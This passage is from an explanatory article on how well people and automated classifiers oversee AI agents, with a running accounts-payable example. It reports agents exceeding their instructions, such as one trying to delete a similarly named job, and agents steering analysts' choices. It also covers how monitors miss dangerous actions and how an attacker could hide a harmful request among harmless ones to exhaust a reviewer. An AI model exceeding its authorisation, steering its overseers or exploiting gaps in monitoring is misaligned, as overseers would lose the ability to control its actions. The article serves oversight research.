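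The survey also suggests that developers who check an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions. Of all the developers, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that wasn't significant. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%) than those who didn't (43%), even after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much the developers used agents. These are self-reports, and people who know about the risks may simply be more willing to admit to approving actions this way.

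### Habituation or justified trust?

The drop from 17% to 5% happened within single sessions. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for a slower change in seven months of public GitHub records from 2025. It covered 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed code changes) submitted by AI agents. Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths, or deciles, by experience.

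| | First decile | Last decile |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments (on particular lines of code) per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Most of the remaining reviews were comments without a verdict rather than rejections. Yu and colleagues compared the first and second halves of each person's reviews and found that overall approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. But only 52% of reviewers became more approving, while 28% became less approving and 20% didn't change.

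Reviewers may have stopped looking closely, or they may have learned that the agents' code was good. Yu and colleagues rule out some simpler explanations. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers didn't become more lenient in general. The agents' changes didn't get smaller, so they probably weren't much easier to review. The number of reviews a person had done predicted approval better than the date did. If the agents had improved for everyone, the date should have mattered more.

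Yu and colleagues conclude that the data fit habituation better than justified trust, mainly because inline comments fell by 22% and the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But better code would produce the same pattern. Reviewers usually comment when they find something to criticise, so if the code improved, an equally careful reviewer would approve more of it and comment less.

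The finding about experience is more persuasive, but it also has a weakness. Someone who has worked with an agent for months may have learned to give it clearer instructions and more suitable tasks, in which case the code they review would improve with their experience, whatever the date. The typical wait for a review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but that includes time in the queue and doesn't show how long anyone spent reading the change.

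Both things probably happened, but the study can't separate them because, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, it didn't measure code quality directly. Researchers could separate them by planting defects in the code under review. If reviewers caught as many in the seventh month as in the first, their attention hadn't declined.

A payments agent that has correctly handled 10,000 honest invoices has earned some trust with honest invoices, but that record is little evidence of how it would handle a doctored one. If the clerk reviewing its work stops checking because of that record, fraud becomes easier.

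### Defects that pass the tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each do six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The researchers had planted the defects, so they knew exactly which code was wrong. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a silent defect, which passed the tests supplied with the task, and in the remaining two it had a visible defect, which made the tests fail. Participants couldn't move on until the tests passed, and the instructions warned them that the tests covered only basic functions.

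Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. Dissanayake and colleagues don't give a rate for the visible defects but report that participants readily identified them. This isn't surprising, because a message with the failed test pointed out the problem. The contrast is good evidence that people respond to a warning, but it doesn't show that they would notice an obvious error without one.

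The paper distinguishes three kinds of oversight:

- **Perceived oversight** is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked.
- **Behavioral oversight** is what they visibly do, such as reading the code or running extra tests.
- **Effective oversight** is whether they find and fix the defect.

In one of the tasks, the agent wrote code to add up members' charges, but the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could rerun the supplied example, ask the agent to check its work, and even test a cancelled charge without seeing anything wrong. Testing a charge together with an equal refund would expose the error, because the total should be zero.

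Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got with each silent defect.

| Stage reached | Number of tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all these stages. The biggest drop was between doing any check and checking something relevant. Most participants would have scored well if judged only by a log of whether they had run extra tests.

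Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, at least for comparing tasks done by the same person. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a full point more thorough on the one they caught. Participants also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though part of that difference must be time spent fixing the code.

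Detection averaged 39% but ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the refunds. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had actually performed, and the detection rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. In the second round, they targeted their checks better and interpreted the results better, but didn't check more often.

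A visible failure may also make people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so this finding needs a larger study before anyone relies on it.

### Showing reviewers more of the agent's work

A better display might direct people's attention if they look in the wrong places. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tried this at Microsoft Research in three studies with 12 participants each. They used Magentic-UI, whose agent works in a web browser and leaves a trace, a record of its steps with explanations and screenshots.

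In the first study, participants used the system as it was. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Many participants found the trace long and repetitive.

The second study tested three kinds of summary. Participants saw a finished task and had to judge whether the answer was correct.

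| Summary | Wrong answers recognised |
|---|---|
| A flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% |
| A short text with links to screenshots | 52% |
| A list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions | 65% |

Each kind of summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can make this worse because it shows a sensible sequence of steps but not the mistake inside one of them.

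For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full trace and linked each item to its evidence. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
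| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The gain in accuracy was two extra correct judgements out of 48. The paper's averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The two extra correct judgements were on right answers that a few people had rejected with the original display. So the new display helped people recognise errors faster, but it didn't help them recognise more, and it made them surer of themselves when they were wrong.

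These results are uncertain because the study had only 12 people. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results. For accuracy it was 0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 0.94, which is consistent with anything from a moderate harm to a large benefit. The interval for speed also includes zero, and the one for misplaced confidence only just excludes it.

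The display's annotations plausibly explain the extra confidence. The researchers wrote them by hand but based them on the agent's own account, so the display showed a green tick beside any requirement that the trace wrongly recorded as met. An approval screen for payments would have the same defect if the tick next to "bank details match" came from the agent rather than from a separate comparison with the company's records.

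### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Dark patterns are designs, such as a pre-ticked box, that steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), Tang, Chen and colleagues built 16 websites with one dark pattern each. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on the other eight.

Participants avoided the manipulation more often with the agent, with the average across the 16 websites rising from 72% to about 85%. Tang and colleagues report an improvement on 14 of the websites, but their results show ten increases, four ties at 100% and two decreases.

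Operator itself may account for much of this result. When Tang and colleagues tested it without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the dark patterns and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five. Those five are a better measure of what a supervisor contributes.

| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful option already selected | 33% | 80% |
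| A confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Relevant information in disguise | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Each percentage comes from about 11 people, so one person changes it by about nine points. Still, the results range from quite good to worse than having no agent. People often accepted the registration because they were used to websites that require an account.

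Supervisors were also less aware of manipulation. They reported no awareness of it in 66% of their answers, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Tang and colleagues call this attentional tunneling. Several participants looked only at the product the agent had chosen and never considered the others on the page. Supervisors often avoided a trick without identifying it, by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected. That's a sensible policy, but it had no downside here because they were watching a recording and nobody was waiting for the order.

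### Comparing the studies

The detection rates in these studies shouldn't be ranked against each other. Approving a command takes seconds, whereas participants spent several minutes on a programming task. The share of faulty work also differed. Two thirds of the programming tasks had a defect, far more than a company would accept from an agent it uses every day.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main gap |
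|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's experiment | How often people and a classifier block the same dangerous commands | Real stakes, and safe commands that either one blocked |
| Claude Code usage data | What large numbers of people do in real work | Whether each decision was right |
| Wu and colleagues' survey | Habits, and the reasons people give | How many errors people catch |
| Yu and colleagues' reviews | How the same people change over months | The quality of the code |
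| Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment | Where a check goes wrong | Ordinary workloads and rare errors |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies | How a display affects speed, accuracy and confidence | Precise estimates |
| Tang and colleagues' experiment | How supervision changes what people notice | A live agent that people can redirect |

Despite these differences, the studies share three findings. People missed many unflagged errors, even in experiments where they had time to look. They were often confident when they were wrong. Their visible activity, such as clicking "approve" or running tests, was a poor measure of whether they had caught the errors.

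The evidence for approval fatigue is weaker than commonly assumed. There is better evidence that reviewers' detection rates start low than that they decline. Anthropic's experiment measured a decline in detection, but it compared different people. Yu and colleagues followed the same people over time but couldn't measure detection. A study that planted several errors for each reviewer over weeks of ordinary work could measure how detection changes in the same person.

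### Where people do better

People seem to catch errors best when they can compare the agent's work with something definite. On one of Tang and colleagues' websites, an extra item appeared in the shopping basket, and 70% of the people working alone noticed and corrected it, because they knew how many they wanted. In the survey, developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line lists of changes) were less likely to approve several risky types of action without close review. The finance clerk can make a similar comparison if the screen shows the 44 pumps billed next to the 40 ordered, or the new bank account next to the old one.

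The person who set the task also knows things that the agent doesn't. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family wasn't from Washington, where residents pay less. Checking the agent's arithmetic wouldn't reveal whether that was true, but the user could answer immediately if asked. Only two participants found out about the assumption, one because the agent asked and the other because they were watching at the right moment. People probably use the same kind of knowledge when they reject plans, which is a good reason to put assumptions in the plan.

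Whether people check an agent's work also depends on timing. Tang and colleagues' participants almost always examined what the agent was doing when it explicitly asked them to confirm a consequential step, such as placing an order, but otherwise tended to let it carry on. These requests are quite different from the permission prompts a developer might see dozens of times in a morning.

Skill in the work itself may also help, as it did with the silent defects. To review the accounts-payable agent, a company should probably choose someone who knows supplier fraud over someone who knows AI tools. It should also show reviewers the errors they missed, since participants improved considerably after seeing their own results.

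### Trained professionals and rare errors

None of these studies measured how well professionals catch rare, high-stakes errors in their own jobs. An accountant who releases real payments can phone the supplier, knows which invoices are odd for the time of year, and has to answer for a loss, all of which should help. But the accountant may also have a daily target and may not have seen a fraud for months.

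People don't necessarily take more care when more is at stake. Wu and colleagues' survey included 65 developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven types of action, these developers reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did.

Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This is sensible, because the classifier misses some dangerous commands and such changes can be very hard to undo. But the experiment didn't test engineers on changes to systems they were responsible for, so its results don't show how many bad changes they would catch.

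Rare errors take a long time to study. Suppose one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent and a clerk reviews 200 a day. The clerk will see a fraud about once every 50 working days, or five times a year. Estimating the clerk's detection rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 frauds, which would take 20 years, or one year with 20 clerks. The company would also have to find the frauds that the clerks missed. Planting errors makes the test much faster, but it also makes errors more common than in normal work, and a clerk who sees one every day may check more carefully than a clerk who sees five a year.

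## Deciding what people review and what machines check

The company can't wait twenty years to learn how well its accountant catches fraud. It has to decide now which of the agent's actions a person should see. The argument for showing people fewer of them goes like this:

1. A reviewer has a limited amount of attention.
2. Routine requests use it up, which leaves less for the dangerous ones.
3. Machines can do some of the checking at least as well.
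4. The company should therefore automate those checks and save people's attention for the rest.

### How scarce attention is

Anthropic's study of its own workforce supports the claim that attention is limited. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, call human attention the bottleneck for what agents produce. By August, employees' interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) reports that, at 250 words a minute, an employee would need 12 hours to read a week of their agents' output in marketing, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

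These figures measure volume more than workload, because nobody needs to read everything an agent writes, and checking a payment takes longer than reading it. The study also found that waiting for human input accounted for 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. That figure measures how long agents sat idle rather than how much work people did, since an agent that asks a question at six in the evening may wait until morning for an answer that takes five seconds.

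The evidence that routine requests use up attention is weaker, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment did badly from the start. People may also use the attention they save on something else. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who no longer approves each action says he usually runs three or four sessions at once. If the clerk's employer adds three more agents as soon as the queue gets shorter, the clerk may get as many requests as before.

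Agents also use people's attention poorly because they don't signal urgency well. An Anthropic engineer quoted by Hochstein compares them to a group of children in which one wants a juice box opened as urgently as another wants help with a bleeding finger.

Sorting the review queue can help people find real threats faster. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft agent that ranks suspicious emails reported by users and explains its verdicts. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many real threats per minute as a control group, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. The ranking and the explanations both made analysts more efficient. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent, but the trial was randomised and the effect is large.

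### A model of a tiring reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates what happens when requests tire the person who answers them. An automated guard gives each action a risk score. Actions below a threshold run without review, and the guard escalates the rest to a person. The person's reliability, meaning the chance of catching a dangerous action, depends on the load ℓ, the number of requests so far:

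r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the number of requests the person can handle before getting tired. With C = 25, this gives:

| Requests so far | Chance of catching a dangerous action |
|---|---|
| Up to 25 | 100% |
| 40 | 70% |
| 50 | 50% |
| 65 or more | 20% |

A dangerous action can get through because the guard never escalated it or because the reviewer missed it. If the guard escalates more, fewer dangerous actions run without review, but the reviewer gets tired sooner and misses more of the ones it escalates.

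Turan tried different thresholds on 125 actions by coding agents.

| Capacity (C) | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, asking the reviewer about every action was less safe than asking about roughly two thirds of them. An overloaded reviewer is also easier to exploit, since an attacker could hide one harmful request among many harmless ones. With C = 25 and 50 harmless actions, the hidden request got through 40% of the time when the guard escalated 88% of routine actions, but the reviewer caught it every time when the guard escalated only 26%.

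The simulation can't show that real reviewers behave this way, because Turan assumed the fatigue formula and no person reviewed anything. Turan also decided alone which of the 125 actions were dangerous, and deliberately included many hard cases. To estimate how much reviewers would disagree, Turan had a language model label the same actions as three different personas. Agreement among the three sets of labels was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model labelled 87 actions safe as the "pragmatic" persona and 45 as the "cautious" one. Turan acknowledges these limits and calls for a study with human reviewers.

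The result also depends on the order of the requests. Even the most tired reviewer in the model catches a fifth of the dangerous actions they see, so escalating a dangerous action always improves the chance of stopping it. Harmless requests that arrive earlier reduce that chance by tiring the reviewer. If the reviewer could take the riskiest actions first, harmless ones at the end of the queue wouldn't affect how many dangerous ones were caught. A coding agent usually needs an answer before it can continue, but payment drafts can wait until the afternoon, so the clerk can review the riskiest first.

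The model assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, which is very generous. If the reviewer performed like Anthropic's testers, at least 83% of dangerous actions would get through at any escalation rate, because Turan's guard can only allow an action or ask the reviewer about it. When human review is this weak, the machine has to be able to block actions itself.

### How auto mode checks an agent's actions

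Claude Code's auto mode does block actions itself. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes how it handles each tool call:

1. Fixed rules apply first. If the user or company has written a rule that denies an action or always requires a prompt, the rule takes effect before any model judges the action, as Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains.
2. Low-risk actions go ahead. These include reading files and editing files inside the project, because the developer can review and undo those edits.
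3. A classifier judges everything else, such as shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might persuade it, or the results of earlier calls, which might contain planted instructions.
4. The classifier first makes a quick decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reasons through the case before making a final decision.
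5. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If the program is running without anyone to ask, it stops.

A separate scan looks for planted instructions in tool results and adds a warning to the agent's context when it finds something suspicious.

The classifier started with more than twenty default rules covering destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work. It counts an action as authorised only if the user asked for it. In one case, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode is designed to block this because the job might belong to someone else. An accounts-payable agent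 could make the same mistake when choosing between two suppliers with similar names.

### How often auto mode is wrong

The March article reports errors separately for the quick decision and the full process.

| Test | Quick decision only | Full process |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked, in 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, out of 52 in which an agent really exceeded its instructions | 6.6% | 17% |
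| Attempts to leak data missed, out of 1,000 synthetic ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower step removes nearly all the false alarms, but it lets more dangerous actions through. That is a sensible trade for a developer, who would soon switch off a tool that blocked one harmless command in twelve. For rare and dangerous actions, a company might prefer to send everything the quick decision flags straight to a person.

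The 17% is the most relevant of these figures because it comes from real actions, but 52 actions are too few to measure it precisely. The 95% confidence interval is about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

Anthropic later worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to strengthen the classifier. Its miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Auto mode also caught about half of the previously missed attacks that Apollo had kept secret from Anthropic, so the improvement wasn't limited to the examples Anthropic had seen. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary work.

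In August, Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode, using real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" meant at least 7 on a 10-point scale, where 7 was damage such as deleting rows from a production database. The gap appeared at every level of severity.

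Users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work, so this result doesn't establish that auto mode prevents more than half of serious harm. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who turns off auto mode and checks each call by hand whenever he works on production infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more production-level accidents even if people review the calls well.

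Counting only flagged sessions can also distort the comparison. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, the same percentages would give 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful auto mode sessions, so auto mode would be slightly worse overall. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind it flagged. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to share data.

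Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. This difference probably works against auto mode, because if its sessions are longer overall, each one has more chances for something to go wrong.

Together with the experiment on paid testers, the comparison makes a good case that auto mode is safer than the clicking it replaces. The comparison doesn't show how auto mode performs against a careful expert. Anthropic's March article says that for someone who already reviews every action carefully, switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards.

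### The ironies of automation

Some critics accept that machines can do the routine checks but think that people will do the remaining ones worse as a result. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) made this argument about operators of industrial plants. A designer who considers operators unreliable tries to eliminate them, but designers make errors too. The operator also keeps whatever tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection with little support (Inner Airmanship, *Isn’t it ironic don’t you think*, 2018). Taking away the easy parts of a job can make its difficult parts harder (quoted in Human Factors 101, *The Ironies of Automation*, 2020). When the automation fails, the operator has to diagnose the fault and take over, using skills that may have deteriorated from lack of practice.

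Suppose machines clear 190 of the day's 200 invoices and the clerk reviews the ten strangest. Because the clerk no longer sees ordinary invoices, they find it harder to tell what is odd for a given supplier in August. If the agent breaks down, the clerk has to match all 200 by hand, perhaps for the first time in a year.

Mitchell and colleagues go further and claim that overseeing agents erodes the skills that oversight requires. People who hand work to an AI have fewer occasions to look for evidence, doubt an answer or build up knowledge, and beginners may never acquire the expertise. Training could make the problem worse. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, training on careless approvals will reward agents for writing confident summaries that are easy to skim, which encourage more careless approvals.

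The evidence for skill loss is suggestive but far from conclusive. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that task is very different from checking payments. Other evidence includes many self-reports. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that concern about losing skills came up in a survey of 132 Anthropic engineers, but such concerns don't measure how much skill anyone has lost.

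Hiring could matter more in the long run. Juniors fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Hochstein points out that if the industry stops hiring junior engineers, it will eventually have no senior ones. Likewise, a finance department that hires no junior clerks would eventually struggle to find people who can recognise fraud.

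Mitchell and colleagues dispute the claim that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, because an agent asks the user to authorise actions within a plan already under way, whereas a search engine returns results for the user to judge.

Approving 200 drafts a day doesn't preserve much of a clerk's skill. The clerk learned what a normal invoice looks like by matching invoices, and stopped matching them when the agent arrived. Mitchell and colleagues recommend limiting approvals to decisions that need human judgement, grouping related actions for review, and letting machines verify properties that need no judgement. They also recommend regular practice without AI. The clerk could match ten random invoices a day before seeing the agent's answers, which would also reveal some of the agent's mistakes. This takes time, and ordinary invoices only partly prepare the clerk for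 a rare fraud, so the practice should include old fraud cases.

### When the checker makes the same mistake

A second model may fail on the same cases as the agent it checks. Suppose the agent writes 1,000 drafts a week, 20 of them wrong, and the checking model missed 10% of wrong drafts in tests. At that rate, two wrong drafts would get through each week. But the agent tends to go wrong on difficult invoices, such as a blurred scan on which a 1 looks like a 7, and the checking model may misread the same digit. If it misses half of the agent's real mistakes, ten get through. The company should therefore test the checking model on mistakes its own agent has made.

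Some of auto mode's misses may be shared mistakes of this kind. An overeager agent takes an action because it assumes the user would want it, and when the classifier missed an action, it had usually wrongly accepted that the user had agreed to it. Hiding the agent's explanations removes one cause of shared mistakes. Using another vendor's model may remove others, although models from different vendors often learn from similar text. A fixed rule that compares the account number in the draft with the one on file avoids the problem, as long as the number on file is right.

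Adding a person doesn't guarantee an independent check, since Anthropic's testers also missed nearly all the dangerous commands that the classifier had allowed. A clerk who reads the same blurred scan as both models can make the same mistake, so the check is much more independent if the clerk phones the supplier instead.

### Who answers for an automatic approval

Responsibility for a payment is easier to trace when a clerk approves it, because the log contains the clerk's name. If a classifier approves a payment and the supplier still isn't paid, the project team can blame the vendor, the vendor can point out that the company chose the settings, and the employee who wrote the rules may have left.

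This is a real problem, but the clerk's name doesn't solve it if the clerk could not have noticed the fraud. The company can instead make someone responsible for each rule. If the head of accounts payable decides that payments under €500 may go out automatically, the log should record that decision and the version of the rule that released each payment. The vendor should also have to announce changes to its classifier, because an update can change which payments go out even if the company hasn't changed its rules.

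The Gusto engineer says of his own agent, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." That is fair to someone who chose automatic approval and understands the risk, but it would be much less fair to a clerk whose employer switched it on for everyone.

### Dividing up the accounts-payable agent's work

The company can assign each action to a fixed rule, an automated check, human approval or later review of a sample. The choice depends on whether the company can undo the action, how much harm the action could do, and whether a person has information that the machine lacks.

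| Action | Can the company undo it? | Possible harm | What a person could add | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the order for today's invoice | Nothing to undo | Small if the data stays inside | Nothing | A fixed rule allows it |
| Match an invoice whose wording differs from the order | Yes, until payment | Small | Usually nothing | A second model checks it, and staff sample the results |
| Pay up to €500 to a supplier whose account hasn't changed in a year | Sometimes | Small for each payment, larger in total | Very little | A fixed rule with a daily limit, then sampling |
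| Pay €48,000 for 40 pumps | Sometimes | Large | Whether the pumps arrived and work | Fixed rules first, then human approval |
| Pay for 44 pumps when the order was for 40 | Sometimes | €4,800 | Whether the buyer agreed to four more | A fixed rule blocks it until the buyer answers |
| Change a supplier's bank account | Yes, but not the payments already sent to it | Very large | A call to a known number | A fixed rule forbids it, and a person makes the change |
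| Send a payment date in a fixed template | No | Small | Very little | A fixed rule allows it, and staff sample the emails |
| Write freely to a supplier | No | A leaked price or an unwanted promise | What the company has already agreed to | An automated check, with human approval for anything about prices or terms |

This arrangement would have stopped the €48,000 fraud at the change of bank account, a day before any reviewer had to notice a wrong number in a normal-looking draft. Some users of auto mode already do something similar. According to Vorwerck, engineers at Nuro and the health company Garner Health kept manual approval for messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so their examples show that this division can work, but not how well it performs.

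People can review each request more carefully when they receive fewer of them. Suppose fixed rules settle 170 of the day's 200 invoices and the second model settles 20, leaving 10 for the clerk. The clerk can review those 10 in an hour, at six minutes each. Giving all 200 the same attention would take 20 hours, so in practice most would get a few seconds.

Sampling finds common errors but usually misses rare ones. If 1% of the automatic payments are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, the chance is only 3%. Sampling would therefore reveal that a new model misreads credit notes, but the company needs fixed rules and phone calls to guard against fraud.

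Turan says the reviewer model is meant for subjective decisions, and that when the correct answer eventually becomes known, as with bank fraud, an organisation should test both the person and the machine against it and use the more accurate one. Most payment errors are eventually discovered, so the company can give old drafts with known outcomes to both the clerk and the automated check, then compare their errors for each type of action. Some frauds will be missing from the old records because nobody discovered them.

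### Do people who set rules and review plans still oversee the agent?

The head of accounts payable sets the €500 limit but never sees most of the payments released under it. The head can still exercise meaningful oversight of the policy by noticing a problem, understanding it and changing the outcome for later payments. To do this, the head must receive the sampling results, have time to read them, and be able to lower the limit or stop the agent without asking the project team. Because the head doesn't oversee each payment, this arrangement is suitable only where the company can tolerate a few mistakes before somebody corrects the rule.

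Reviewing plans seems more demanding because the reviewer has to think about the particular task, but agents can influence that thinking. In *Who's Aligned to Whom*, a randomised trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 50 professional analysts used Claude Code to study data and recommend a policy. They had to make four decisions about method, each with two defensible options. Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

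Having an opinion beforehand gave analysts limited protection. When the agent argued against a preference they had already expressed, they switched 60% of the time, compared with 6% when it agreed, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*. This casts some doubt on a remedy that Mitchell and colleagues suggest, having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's.

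Afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments to justify their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A company that asks its plan reviewers for written reasons might therefore get good reasons that came from the agent.

Following the agent wasn't a mistake in this trial, because both options were reasonable and the agent argued honestly. The analysts may have found its arguments convincing, or may not have cared much which method they used. The trial can't show how many would have accepted a bad plan. Three of the 50 made serious errors of method, compared with six of the 11 analysts who worked without AI, but those 11 had chosen to work without it and were less experienced on average.

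For the accounts-payable agent, the danger is greatest when a plan involves a choice that the reviewer doesn't notice. "Resolve the pump discrepancy by checking the delivery record" sounds sensible, and a manager may approve it without considering that the buyer might never have ordered the extra four pumps. The agent could give equal prominence to a second plan, "ask the buyer", and recommend neither. The trial didn't test this, but the manager would at least know there was a decision to make.
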